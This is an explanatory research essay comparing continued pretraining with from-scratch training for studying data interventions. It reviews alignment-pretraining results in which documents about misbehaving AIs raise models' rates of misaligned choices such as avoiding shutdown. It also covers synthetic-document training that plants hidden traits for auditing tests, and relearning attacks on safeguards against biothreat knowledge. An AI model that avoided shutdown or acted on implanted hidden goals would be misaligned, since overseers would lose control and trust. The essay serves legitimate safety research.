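# Continued pretraining from released checkpoints as a substitute for training from scratch

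## What continued pretraining replaces and what it saves

Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a language model that has already been pretrained. Developers use it to add a language or a specialist field to a model. Researchers also use it to study how training text shapes a model's behaviour, because most of them cannot afford the more rigorous method of training two models from random weights on corpora that differ only in the text under study. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) calls this method a controlled pretraining experiment and points out that what a single project can expect to learn often does not justify the cost of training a general-purpose model. With continued pretraining, researchers instead take a model that someone else has released, train it further on modified text and measure what changes.

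### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (usually billions of numbers), to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A *from-scratch run* starts with random weights and trains on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is a *checkpoint*.

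Most large models now go through several training stages. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the institute released the data and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of midtraining, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. *Midtraining* is a late stage of base-model training with a changed data mix, which in Olmo 3 favours code, mathematics and question answering. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, usually through a combination of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (training on a reward for good answers).

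Researchers disagree about how to distinguish midtraining from continued pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang et al., 2025) reserves "midtraining" for a planned stage that keeps some of the old data and continues the earlier learning-rate schedule. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) treats continued pretraining as the limiting case of midtraining in which the share of general data falls to zero. Defining continued pretraining broadly, as any further next-token training of a pretrained model, suits experiments better because the share of old data is then one more setting to choose and report.

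The *learning rate* sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and a schedule varies it over the run. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually from an early peak until the end. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises it briefly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it sharply in the last part. Both schedules end with a low rate, so continuing from a finished model usually requires raising it again, which is called *rewarming*. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reported that rewarming speeds up both learning of the new text and forgetting of the old.

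The *optimizer state* is a set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights. AdamW, a common choice, tracks averages of each parameter's recent gradients (the direction and size of change that would reduce the error) and of their squares, and uses both to scale the next step. Kotha and Liang (2026) note in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that released models have often reached the end of their training schedule and come without this state. *Replay* means mixing text from the earlier training distribution into the new data, mainly to limit forgetting. Kotha and Liang draw fresh samples from that distribution rather than repeating the same documents.

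### The wanted effect and the measured effect

Let D be an ordinary corpus, and D′ the same corpus after a *data intervention*, meaning that someone has added, removed or rewritten documents. Let m be a measure of behaviour. For a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, m is typically the rate at which a model makes a certain choice. The effect a researcher wants is

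W = m(from-scratch run on D′) − m(from-scratch run on D)

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured this quantity directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the material about AI systems. For some models, about one per cent of the tokens came from *synthetic documents*, which are machine-written texts in the style of pretraining data. These documents were about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each base model scenarios with two options, addressing it as an AI assistant, and counted how often it chose the misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown. On the questions that the synthetic documents covered, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved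 AIs lowered the rate to 9 per cent, and adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51 per cent. So W is −36 percentage points for the first intervention and +6 for the second.

The shortcut has a different starting point. Call the released checkpoint θ. A *branch* is a run that starts from θ and differs from other runs in a stated way. Let E be the ordinary text for the extra training and E′ the same text after the intervention. What the shortcut measures is

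M = m(θ continued on E′) − m(θ continued on E)

The run that M subtracts is the *control branch*: same number of tokens, same schedule, same code, no intervention. It is tempting to skip it and compare the treated branch with the released model itself, which costs nothing. That comparison mixes two things:

m(θ continued on E′) − m(θ) = M + [m(θ continued on E) − m(θ)]

The bracket contains the effects of the extra tokens and the new learning-rate cycle on their own. Not all studies control for these effects. Tice and colleagues also trained late variants of their models on one billion further tokens, half synthetic and half replay, but compared them with baselines that never received the extra billion, so their results include these effects. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained their control models on the same number of tokens from unrelated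 documents. Liu and colleagues likewise continued training a control model on the original web text.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran the strictest version in *Rewriting History*. They took an intermediate Olmo 2 checkpoint with its optimizer state, edited selected documents in the batch that had originally followed it, and retrained on both the original and the edited batch in the same order. Runs on identical data still produced different results, which they attributed to noise from splitting the work across many GPUs, so they repeated each condition three to five times. Both W and M are therefore averages over possible runs, and one pair of models gives only a noisy estimate of either. Tice and colleagues did not have the compute to train their 6.9-billion-parameter models with several random seeds, but a branch takes little enough compute to repeat.

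Plain subtraction works poorly when m is a rate, because a from-scratch baseline and a released model seldom start from the same rate. Researchers usually convert each rate p to *log-odds*, ln(p/(1−p)), before subtracting. The fall from 45 to 9 per cent takes the log-odds from −0.20 to −2.31, a shift of −2.11. A released model that starts at 10 per cent cannot fall by 36 points, but the same log-odds shift would bring it to about 1.3 per cent. Treating equal shifts as equal influence is a convention and could be wrong in a given case. Log-odds are also undefined at exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so rates near the ends need many test questions.

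### Why the two effects can differ

Nothing guarantees that M equals W, even with a perfect control branch. Four things can drive them apart.

**Order of exposure.** Continued pretraining puts the documents under study last, whereas a from-scratch run can place them anywhere in the corpus. Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint noise to parts of a training corpus as a watermark and could detect the later watermarks more reliably. They interpret this as a sign that late data influence the final model disproportionately. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was fine-tuned on six datasets in succession, its internal activations for those datasets lined up in the order of training. Thirty further passes over all six datasets mixed together did not erase the pattern.

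The released model has already trained on D, or something like it. If the intervention removes documents, the branch can omit them only from the extra text. Nadkarni and colleagues met this problem when they removed from one batch every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". Accuracy on the facts the model had learned during that part of training dropped but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline of guessing the most common answer. One explanation they offer is that the model had already seen those facts in earlier batches.

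**The training state.** The learning rate and optimizer state at the branch point affect how much the model learns from each document. In Kotha and Liang's 150-million-parameter models, the usual restart, with a fresh optimizer and a second learning-rate cycle, needed between 2.8 and 9.9 times as much target text to match a single continuous schedule. They suspect that resetting the optimizer and rewarming the learning rate caused the gap. Preserving the training state does not always help, though. In a 2,500-step test in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), the control that kept its optimizer and schedule ended up worse than the control that started both afresh. A control branch cancels part of the training state's effect, since both branches start with the same optimizer state and follow the same schedule, but it cannot make the model respond to the intervention as it would have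 in the middle of a long run.

Dose includes both the number of altered tokens and their share of the surrounding text. The from-scratch models of Tice and colleagues received about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens at a share of one per cent, while their continued-pretraining variants received 0.5 billion at a share of fifty per cent. A researcher cannot simply trade number against share, because the right share depends on timing. Liu and colleagues found that models tolerated a high share of added code early in training but needed a lower share later.

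### The saving in compute

The standard estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to compute its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. A more detailed count for Llama 2 models in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12 to 20 per cent higher than this estimate. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) shows that the formula stays close for them if only those active parameters are counted. The calculation is the same for every training stage, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses it for both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

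Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens takes 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 550 × 10⁹, or about 2.3 × 10²², operations. Training it on one billion further tokens takes about 4.1 × 10¹⁹, or 1/550 as many. Errors in the factor of 6 largely cancel in this ratio, because the model is the same in both cases. Five treated branches and five control branches would together use less than two per cent of the compute of a single from-scratch run. Tice and colleagues report roughly 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each of their from-scratch runs, so one branch would take about 36 GPU-hours.

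Post-training reduces the saving, because studying how an assistant behaves requires post-training every branch. In Tice and colleagues' work, the supervised stage alone used about 4 billion tokens, four times as many as the continued pretraining. With that stage included, a branch takes 5 billion tokens, about 1/110 of the 554 billion for a from-scratch model. This is still a large saving, but most of the branch's tokens go to a stage the experiment was not about. Production models need even more post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 H100s, including nine days of post-training.

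A second shortcut is to train on the synthetic documents after post-training, so that post-training doesn't have to be repeated. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this common practice and show that it does damage. They propose grafting, which means training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting change in weights to the existing assistant. This also avoids repeating post-training, but it assumes that the weight changes from document training and post-training simply add up.

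### Three uses of the same procedure

Papers often run together three uses of continued pretraining, and a result that is good enough for one may be worthless for another.

The most demanding use of continued pretraining is imitating a from-scratch intervention, where the researcher wants W and hopes that M is close to it. Bordt and Pawelczyk planned to put ten data experiments into a single training run, so they first used continued pretraining from existing checkpoints to test whether the experiments would interfere with one another. They found the interactions negligible. Such a test is useful only if branches predict full runs.

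Late training can also be the object of study. A developer who plans to add documents about good conduct during midtraining wants to know what that stage achieves, and M is the answer. Baines and colleagues, for example, trained base models on documents about fictional shipping dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then fine-tuned them on assignments where following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflict, GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured profit instead, the figure fell to 13 per cent. This result shows how well the effects of a late stage withstand post-training, but leaves open whether the same documents would have had a more lasting effect if spread through the whole of pretraining.

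Among the uses of continued pretraining, building test models depends least on how a trait would arise in ordinary pretraining. The researcher wants a model with a chosen trait, often a hidden one, to try out detection methods on. *AuditBench* (2026) built a collection of such models, using 40,000 synthetic documents per behaviour and a classifier to score how strongly the trained model showed it. The trait must be present and the rest of the model intact, but the training can cause other changes. When Nutter and colleagues followed the AuditBench recipe on an already post-trained Qwen3-14B, the resulting models gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, against 1 per cent before the training and 25 per cent with grafting. An auditing method might detect that damage and miss the trait.

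*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) shows how easily a study of late training can become a claim about training from scratch. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. They call this midtraining, describe it as mechanically equivalent to the synthetic-document training used for test models, and suggest that its effect may be a lower bound on what mixing the documents in throughout pretraining would achieve. Their measurements do support a claim about late training. The documents raised scores on an animal-welfare test to 77 per cent, against 40 per cent for question-and-answer training, and the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. But the lower bound needs evidence from models trained from scratch. Midtraining could just as well overstate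 the effect, because the documents come last and make up most of the extra text.

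## Comparing early and late insertion of documents: studies that ran both

Brazilek and Tidmarsh take their lower bound from a single source, Tice and colleagues, whom they cite for the finding that documents about AI work somewhat less well near the end of training. Tice and colleagues trained models with both early and late insertion. Their post-trained models were mostly consistent with that finding for documents about well-behaved AIs, but for documents about misbehaving AIs, the early and late models ended up on opposite sides of the baseline.

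### Three times to add the same documents

Tice and colleagues used 4,174 two-option questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from published texts on AI safety. For 2,671 of them, called the article questions, other language models wrote research papers, news reports, textbook chapters, stories and other documents about AIs in similar situations. Each article question has about 2,800 documents in which the AI acts well and nearly as many in which it acts badly. The other 1,503 questions, called the textbook questions, have no matching documents and test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

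The *throughout* models received about 5 billion synthetic tokens during pretraining and another 500 million during midtraining. The *midtraining* models started from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint and received only the 500 million. The *continued-pretraining* models, which used the shortcut, started from the finished baseline and trained on the same 500 million tokens with an equal amount of replay. Midtraining had already lowered the learning rate to zero, so the extra run raised it to the midtraining peak again and brought it back to zero over about 240 updates.

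Tice and colleagues also trained a model on filtered data. A blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data as text about AI, and they replaced it with other documents from the corpus. They then added the documents about well-behaved AIs to the filtered corpus at the same three points. Every model went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The figures for post-trained models come from tests without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation).

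| Corpus and added documents | When added | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, none (baseline) | – | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Ordinary, well-behaved AIs | Throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, well-behaved AIs | Midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
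| Ordinary, well-behaved AIs | Continued pretraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary, misbehaving AIs | Throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary, misbehaving AIs | Midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Ordinary, misbehaving AIs | Continued pretraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Filtered, none | – | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Filtered, well-behaved AIs | Throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
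| Filtered, well-behaved AIs | Midtraining | 2.3 | 0.8 | 20.4 | 16.1 |
| Filtered, well-behaved AIs | Continued pretraining | 2.8 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 |

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Before post-training, continued pretraining overstated the effect of inserting the documents throughout pretraining. The continued-pretraining model chose the misaligned action on 0.9 per cent of article questions, against 9.2 per cent for the model with documents inserted throughout, although it was trained on about one eleventh as many synthetic tokens. Continued pretraining lowered the log-odds of the misaligned action by 4.5 from the baseline, and insertion throughout lowered them by 2.1.

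After post-training, the two models' rates were close, at 15.2 and 13.2 per cent. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats, and the standard errors across formats were 0.7 and 1.5 points, so wording could account for most of the difference. When the system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, the rates were 9.4 and 9.3 per cent. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can add such documents late and may not need to start from the beginning.

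The two models ended with similar rates, but post-training erased about three quarters of the continued-pretraining model's shift in log-odds and only about two fifths of the throughout model's. Both models became more misaligned during post-training. Tice and colleagues suspect this happened because their documents deal with AIs that deceive or seek power, while the safety examples in post-training mostly deal with users who ask for something harmful. If longer post-training kept erasing the continued-pretraining model's shift faster, the two models' rates would diverge again.

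Nobody has tested whether the effects in these models survive reinforcement learning or reasoning training, both of which Tice and colleagues left out. When they fine-tuned their post-trained models on a further 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, misalignment rates stayed about the same. Baines and colleagues describe the evidence from other projects as mixed. The effects of constitution-based documents persisted through reinforcement learning in one project, but midtraining effects tended to disappear during reasoning training in another.

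The results do not follow a simple trend with insertion time. The midtraining model was trained on the same 500 million synthetic tokens as the continued-pretraining model, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action on 24.2 per cent of article questions, more than either of the other models. Synthetic documents made up one per cent of the training mix in midtraining and half in continued pretraining. The higher concentration and later timing may both have helped the continued-pretraining model, but the design changes them together, so their effects cannot be separated.

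On the filtered corpus, even the ranking depended on the system prompt. Without one, continued pretraining gave the lowest rate on article questions, 11.9 per cent against 15.6 for insertion throughout. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant." the order reversed, to 14.5 against 10.6. Filtering on its own lowered the base model's rate from 44.7 to 30.9 per cent, but after post-training the gap was only four points without a system prompt and about ten with the assistant prompt. The filtered model has no late counterpart, because further training cannot remove text from a model's earlier training.

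### Documents about misbehaving AIs

For these documents, the result depends on the choice of design. The next table gives the difference in misalignment from the post-trained baseline, in percentage points, under each of the four system prompts that Tice and colleagues tried. A positive number means more misalignment.

| System prompt | Questions | Throughout | Midtraining | Continued pretraining |
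|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Article | −8.0 | +9.7 | +10.8 |
| AI assistant | Article | −14.2 | +5.8 | +6.5 |
| Helpful AI assistant | Article | −15.7 | +6.0 | +6.8 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless | Article | −12.6 | +8.8 | +9.1 |
| None | Textbook | −10.2 | +8.7 | +9.8 |
| AI assistant | Textbook | −19.7 | +2.5 | +3.8 |
| Helpful AI assistant | Textbook | −20.6 | +2.6 | +4.3 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless | Textbook | −16.8 | +6.7 | +6.8 |

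In all eight rows, late insertion raised the misalignment rate and insertion throughout lowered it. The decreases are large compared with the variation across question formats, and the smallest is nearly four standard errors. The increases are less certain. Without a system prompt, continued pretraining raised the rate on article questions by more than four standard errors, but on textbook questions with the assistant prompt the increase was little more than one. A cautious reading is that late insertion left the assistant somewhat more misaligned, while insertion throughout left it clearly less misaligned.

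A researcher with only the continued-pretraining model would have predicted the wrong direction for the from-scratch result. Checking the base model would not have revealed the error, because at that stage inserting documents throughout pretraining also raised misalignment, by six points on article questions, and the two designs' effects differed only in size.

Tice and colleagues explain the reversal by citing *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, to which they added posts from the forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the corpus. They trained two models per mix, with different random seeds. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to detect in their internal activations with a simple classifier. When the researchers steered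 those activations away from toxicity during generation, the models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic text than those trained on none.

Li and colleagues explain this geometrically. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share directions in its activation space. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. In a toy transformer, entanglement fell as the share of training data about a concept grew. A model that has read plenty of toxic text should therefore have a more separate direction for toxicity, which later interventions can suppress without disturbing much else. By the same reasoning, early exposure to the misalignment documents would give post-training a clearer target.

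This can be only part of the explanation. On the log-odds scale, post-training lowered the baseline's misalignment on article questions by about 0.4. It lowered the three models that had read about misbehaving AIs by 1.0 (throughout), 0.9 (midtraining) and 1.2 (continued pretraining). Post-training therefore removed more misalignment from models that had read about it, as Li and colleagues' account would predict, but it did so whether the reading came early or late. The designs differed in how far the documents had raised misalignment before post-training, which was 0.2 for the throughout model and 0.9 and 1.2 for the late ones. The extra reduction was large enough to offset the rise only in the throughout model, which ended up less misaligned than the baseline. These figures are approximate because the base and post-trained tests use slightly different prompts. Li and colleagues mixed in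 their toxic text from the start in every run, so their experiments cannot show whether timing matters.

It is harder to explain why the throughout documents raised the base rate so little. During midtraining, the throughout model received the same dose of bad examples as the midtraining model, on top of the 5 billion tokens it had already read. Yet its misalignment rate at the end of midtraining was 50.8 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the midtraining model. The earlier documents seem to have weakened the effect of the later ones. Tice and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 updates, or about 8.4 billion tokens. The throughout model's misalignment fell substantially over the first interval of midtraining, before any post-training, even though the rate of bad examples stayed the same. They did not expect this and found no obvious error in the set-up to explain it. Midtraining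 also adds a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so part of the drop could reflect a change in how the model handles the test format.

### What the comparison cannot separate

These models differ in several ways besides when the documents were inserted. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the throughout models were trained on about ten times as much synthetic text as the late models, and they find it surprising that the late models did so well. They also note that misalignment rates settled early in midtraining, which suggests that much less synthetic text would have been enough. No model was trained on 500 million synthetic tokens spread over the whole of training, so the results don't show whether the 5 billion early tokens mattered because they came early or because there were so many of them.

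Recency is also uncontrolled, since every design ends with synthetic text and only the concentration changes. The tests may favour late insertion too. If the 500 million tokens cover the article questions evenly, there are roughly 250 documents per question, each about a situation close to the one in the test. When Tice and colleagues used fiction about kindly AIs during midtraining on the filtered corpus, it did much worse. They suggest the difference may come mainly from how closely their main documents resemble the test questions. Late insertion might have less effect on a behaviour that depends on broad reading.

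The continued-pretraining models have no control branch. The models given synthetic documents throughout training were also trained on one per cent more text than the baseline, because Tice and colleagues added the documents on top of the baseline's 550 billion tokens, but this difference probably matters little.

Comparing the two continued-pretraining models on the ordinary corpus gets around the missing control. They had the same number of tokens, schedule and replay share, and differed only in whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effects of the shared extra training. On article questions, the gap between them was 73 points before post-training and 31 after. For the two models trained with the documents throughout, it was 42 and 14. By this measure, continued pretraining exaggerated the influence of the documents at both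 stages, by a factor of about two after post-training. The close match between 15.2 and 13.2 per cent makes continued pretraining look like a better substitute than the full set of models suggests.

Each design was run only once per condition, so the paper's standard errors cover variation across question formats but not variation between training runs. Some of the capability scores suggest that variation between runs is considerable. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the model given synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training scored 74 per cent when trained on the ordinary corpus and 84 per cent when trained on the filtered one, while the two models without synthetic documents scored 85 and 83 per cent. Tice and colleagues think the reshuffled order of the training data may have caused such fluctuations.

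The late models share the baseline's pretraining run, so they inherit any peculiarities of that run, which the throughout models do not. The baseline came from an earlier project and has the strongest tendency of all the models to favour an option for its position in the list. Tice and colleagues average over both orders of the options, so a model choosing by position alone would score 50 per cent. This tendency probably raises the baseline's misalignment rate slightly, and all three other from-scratch models in the main comparison scored lower than the baseline after post-training. An inflated baseline would make decreases look larger and increases smaller. It would not explain the 19-point gap between the post-trained throughout and continued-pretraining models trained on documents about misbehaving AIs, which is stronger evidence that the two designs give different results. Repeating the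 throughout run two or three times would show whether the gap is real. Each repetition would take about 20,000 H100 hours.

### Relabelling text from the start or near the end

An earlier experiment kept the documents and their order fixed and varied only the point in training at which their labels appeared. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens, a scale small enough for many full runs. They wanted models that avoid toxic language, personal information such as e-mail addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide.

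Their most successful method, conditional training, keeps the bad text in the corpus and labels it. An automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of code, and a marker for good or bad goes in front of it. The model learns to continue both kinds, so giving it the good marker at generation time tends to produce good text. With markers from the start, a classifier assigned the model's samples an average toxicity probability of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

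Korbak and colleagues made the late versions by taking checkpoints from the ordinary run after 50 and 90 per cent of the data and training on the remainder with markers. They kept the same batches in the same order, restarted the learning-rate schedule and searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each task. The model with markers from the start produced 1.3 detected items of personal information per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 for the model with markers for the last half and 2.3 for the one with markers for the last tenth. The late models also did clearly worse on toxicity than the model with markers from the start.

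The gap was wider when another language model, InstructGPT, wrote prompts meant to draw out bad text. In each round it wrote new prompts, using earlier successful ones as examples. The model with early markers took ten rounds to reach the personal-information score that a model with late markers reached after one. Using markers from the start always worked better than adding them for the last tenth of training, and usually better than adding them for the last half.

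Timing and dose also change together here. The late models saw labels on half or a tenth as much text as the early ones, and Korbak and colleagues link alignment to the quantity of feedback a model receives. Their comparison is still better controlled than Tice and colleagues' in one respect, because every model read the same documents and nearly the same number of tokens.

### Adding specialist text before fine-tuning

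A third comparison concerns specialist knowledge. For *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models at DatologyAI on 200 billion tokens of general text. In some runs, 0.1 to 5 per cent of the tokens came from a collection of about 300 million tokens of chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs. At 5 per cent, the model read the collection about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection, stopping when the error on held-out text from that field no longer fell.

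Both designs therefore end with the same specialist text, which controls for recency. Early exposure lowered the final error by 2.0 per cent for music, 1.5 for proofs and 0.8 for chemistry. The early models needed 1.4 to 1.75 times fewer tokens to reach the error that late-only models achieved after 200 billion tokens of pretraining. On multiple-choice questions from matching fields, early exposure raised accuracy by up to 6 points in mathematics and 4 in music theory.

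Baek and colleagues also tested replay, which is commonly used in continued pretraining, by making general text 10 or 20 per cent of the late training mix. Replay slowed overfitting (in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text), but a late-only model with 10 per cent replay still performed well below an early model with none. They attribute the gap to how quickly a model overfits a scarce collection when it trains on nothing else. In fine-tuning, held-out error began to rise after about five passes. When the specialist text is mixed with general text during pretraining, the model can train on the collection dozens of times without memorising it to the same degree.

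The advantage reverses for smaller collections. With 30 million tokens of music, the best approach was to take the checkpoint at 180 billion tokens and mix in one per cent of music for the last 20 billion, before the usual fine-tuning. This beat every run that had music from the start, including one with a 0.1 per cent share throughout pretraining, which saw the same 200 million music tokens in total as the late run. With only 3 million tokens of music, the late run overfitted as well.

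### Why early exposure wins in some studies

The studies measure different outcomes. Tice and colleagues measure which of two described actions a model chooses, and a model can learn from a modest number of documents that AIs choose the cautious action in such situations. The continued-pretraining model's misalignment rate had already fallen below one per cent before post-training, so more text could hardly lower it further. Baek and colleagues measure how well a model predicts new chemistry or music, which keeps improving with more learning, and small differences remain visible. Korbak and colleagues count rare lapses in free text, including text written under pressure from an adversary. A two-option test could miss such lapses entirely.

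The late runs also differed in how much data they had. Korbak and colleagues used fewer labelled examples in theirs. Baek and colleagues trained for plenty of steps but on only one small collection, and their models overfitted. Tice and colleagues used 500 million tokens of fresh synthetic text, enough to avoid both problems. Baek and colleagues also found in a translation experiment that early exposure helps less when the general corpus already contains related text. The web corpus used by Tice and colleagues contained a good deal of text about AI, so their late documents could build on what the model already knew.

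Starting late is a particular disadvantage for relabelling. In Korbak and colleagues' late runs, the model had already trained on half or nine tenths of the corpus as ordinary text before the markers appeared. It had learned to imitate all of that text, including the parts they wanted it to avoid, and training with the markers had to reverse this. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs required less of a change, because the baseline already chose the aligned action slightly more often than not. Continued pretraining from a released checkpoint is therefore less suitable for testing an intervention that changes how a model learns from its whole corpus than for testing one that adds new documents.

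## Judging whether further training can imitate a filtered corpus

Filtering the text used for further training doesn't undo a released model's earlier training on the unwanted documents, so a filtered corpus is harder to imitate than one with added documents. If the further-trained model scores badly on the filtered subject, the researcher still has to find out whether it has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it.

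### Why leaving text out gives no signal

Training on an added document makes its contents more probable, but a removed document contributes no gradient, and the remaining documents don't directly train the model against what it learned about the subject earlier. That knowledge can fade only through forgetting, when updates for other text happen to change the weights it depends on.

Let m be accuracy on questions about the withheld subject. Let F be the accuracy that the treated branch loses through forgetting, and G the accuracy that the control branch gains from reading more about the subject. The shortcut then measures

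M = −(F + G)

whereas the wanted effect W is minus everything the model gained from the subject over the whole of training. Suppose that gain was eight points. If the treated branch forgets one point and the control branch gains one, M is −2, and the shortcut misses three quarters of the effect.

F should grow with the learning rate and the number of tokens, and it also depends on how much the withheld subject overlaps with the remaining text. Overlap probably slows forgetting in most cases. For example, training on general biology text reinforces much of what a model needs for a specialised branch of biology. Documents that the filter misses have the same effect. A researcher could raise the learning rate until the subject disappears, but this would also damage unrelated abilities, and a model trained on filtered text from the start need not have that damage.

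### What filtering from the start achieves

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data can keep a model from learning biology relevant to biological threats. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a phase they call annealing, on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

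The stronger filter removed any document containing two or more of 6,178 blocklisted technical terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the midtraining documents. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The weaker filter passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which returned many of them to the corpus.

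The researchers tested each model on questions from a public benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They dropped the multiple-choice questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each option separately and took the one with the highest probability, corrected for length, as the model's answer. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either version. The last column of the table averages four tests of general knowledge and language understanding.

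| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice, % | Options not shown, % | General tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

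With the blocklist applied in both phases, W is −7.6 points on multiple choice and −11.9 when the model doesn't see the options. On the second test, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their general scores stayed close to the baseline's or rose slightly, so the loss was specific to the subject.

None of the finished models shows the effect of late filtering alone, because every filtered model was trained on filtered text in both phases. The four combinations show that the strength of the midtraining filter mattered little once the pretraining data had been filtered. Switching from the weaker to the stronger midtraining filter raised multiple-choice accuracy by about 1.4 points and lowered accuracy on the other test by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Sampling error is about 1.6 points on 868 questions and 1.3 points on 1,076, so these differences could be noise. They also come from models trained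 on very little text about the subject before midtraining, whereas a released model has already been trained on a lot of it.

The blocklist flagged about 35 million pretraining documents and about 8 million midtraining documents. A model whose data was filtered only in midtraining would therefore have trained on roughly four fifths of the flagged documents before filtering began.

### Telling suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge

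A model can score low on a subject because it never learned it or because later training suppressed what it learned. O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data with models made by applying a safeguard called circuit breaking to the finished, unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains small add-on weight matrices so that harmful text no longer produces the internal activations it used to, while activations on ordinary text stay roughly the same. The circuit-broken models showed slightly less knowledge of the subject than the filtered ones on multiple choice and slightly more on the other test. Nobody could tell from these scores alone which models had never learned the subject.

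A relearning test can help show whether a model still holds knowledge of the withheld subject. The researcher briefly trains the model under test and a model never exposed to the subject on the same documents about it, in the same order and at the same learning rate, and records how fast each one's accuracy rises. A model that still holds the knowledge should improve faster, because training only has to make the knowledge accessible again, while the never-exposed model has to learn it from the documents. If the never-exposed model needs n₀ tokens to reach a chosen accuracy and the model under test needs n₁, then 1 − n₁/n₀ is the fraction of those training tokens that earlier exposure saved.

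O'Brien and colleagues used the test to judge how well their safeguards resist tampering. They trained each model on 24,453 papers for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and repeated this four times per model. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added afterwards. Earlier safeguards of that kind had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

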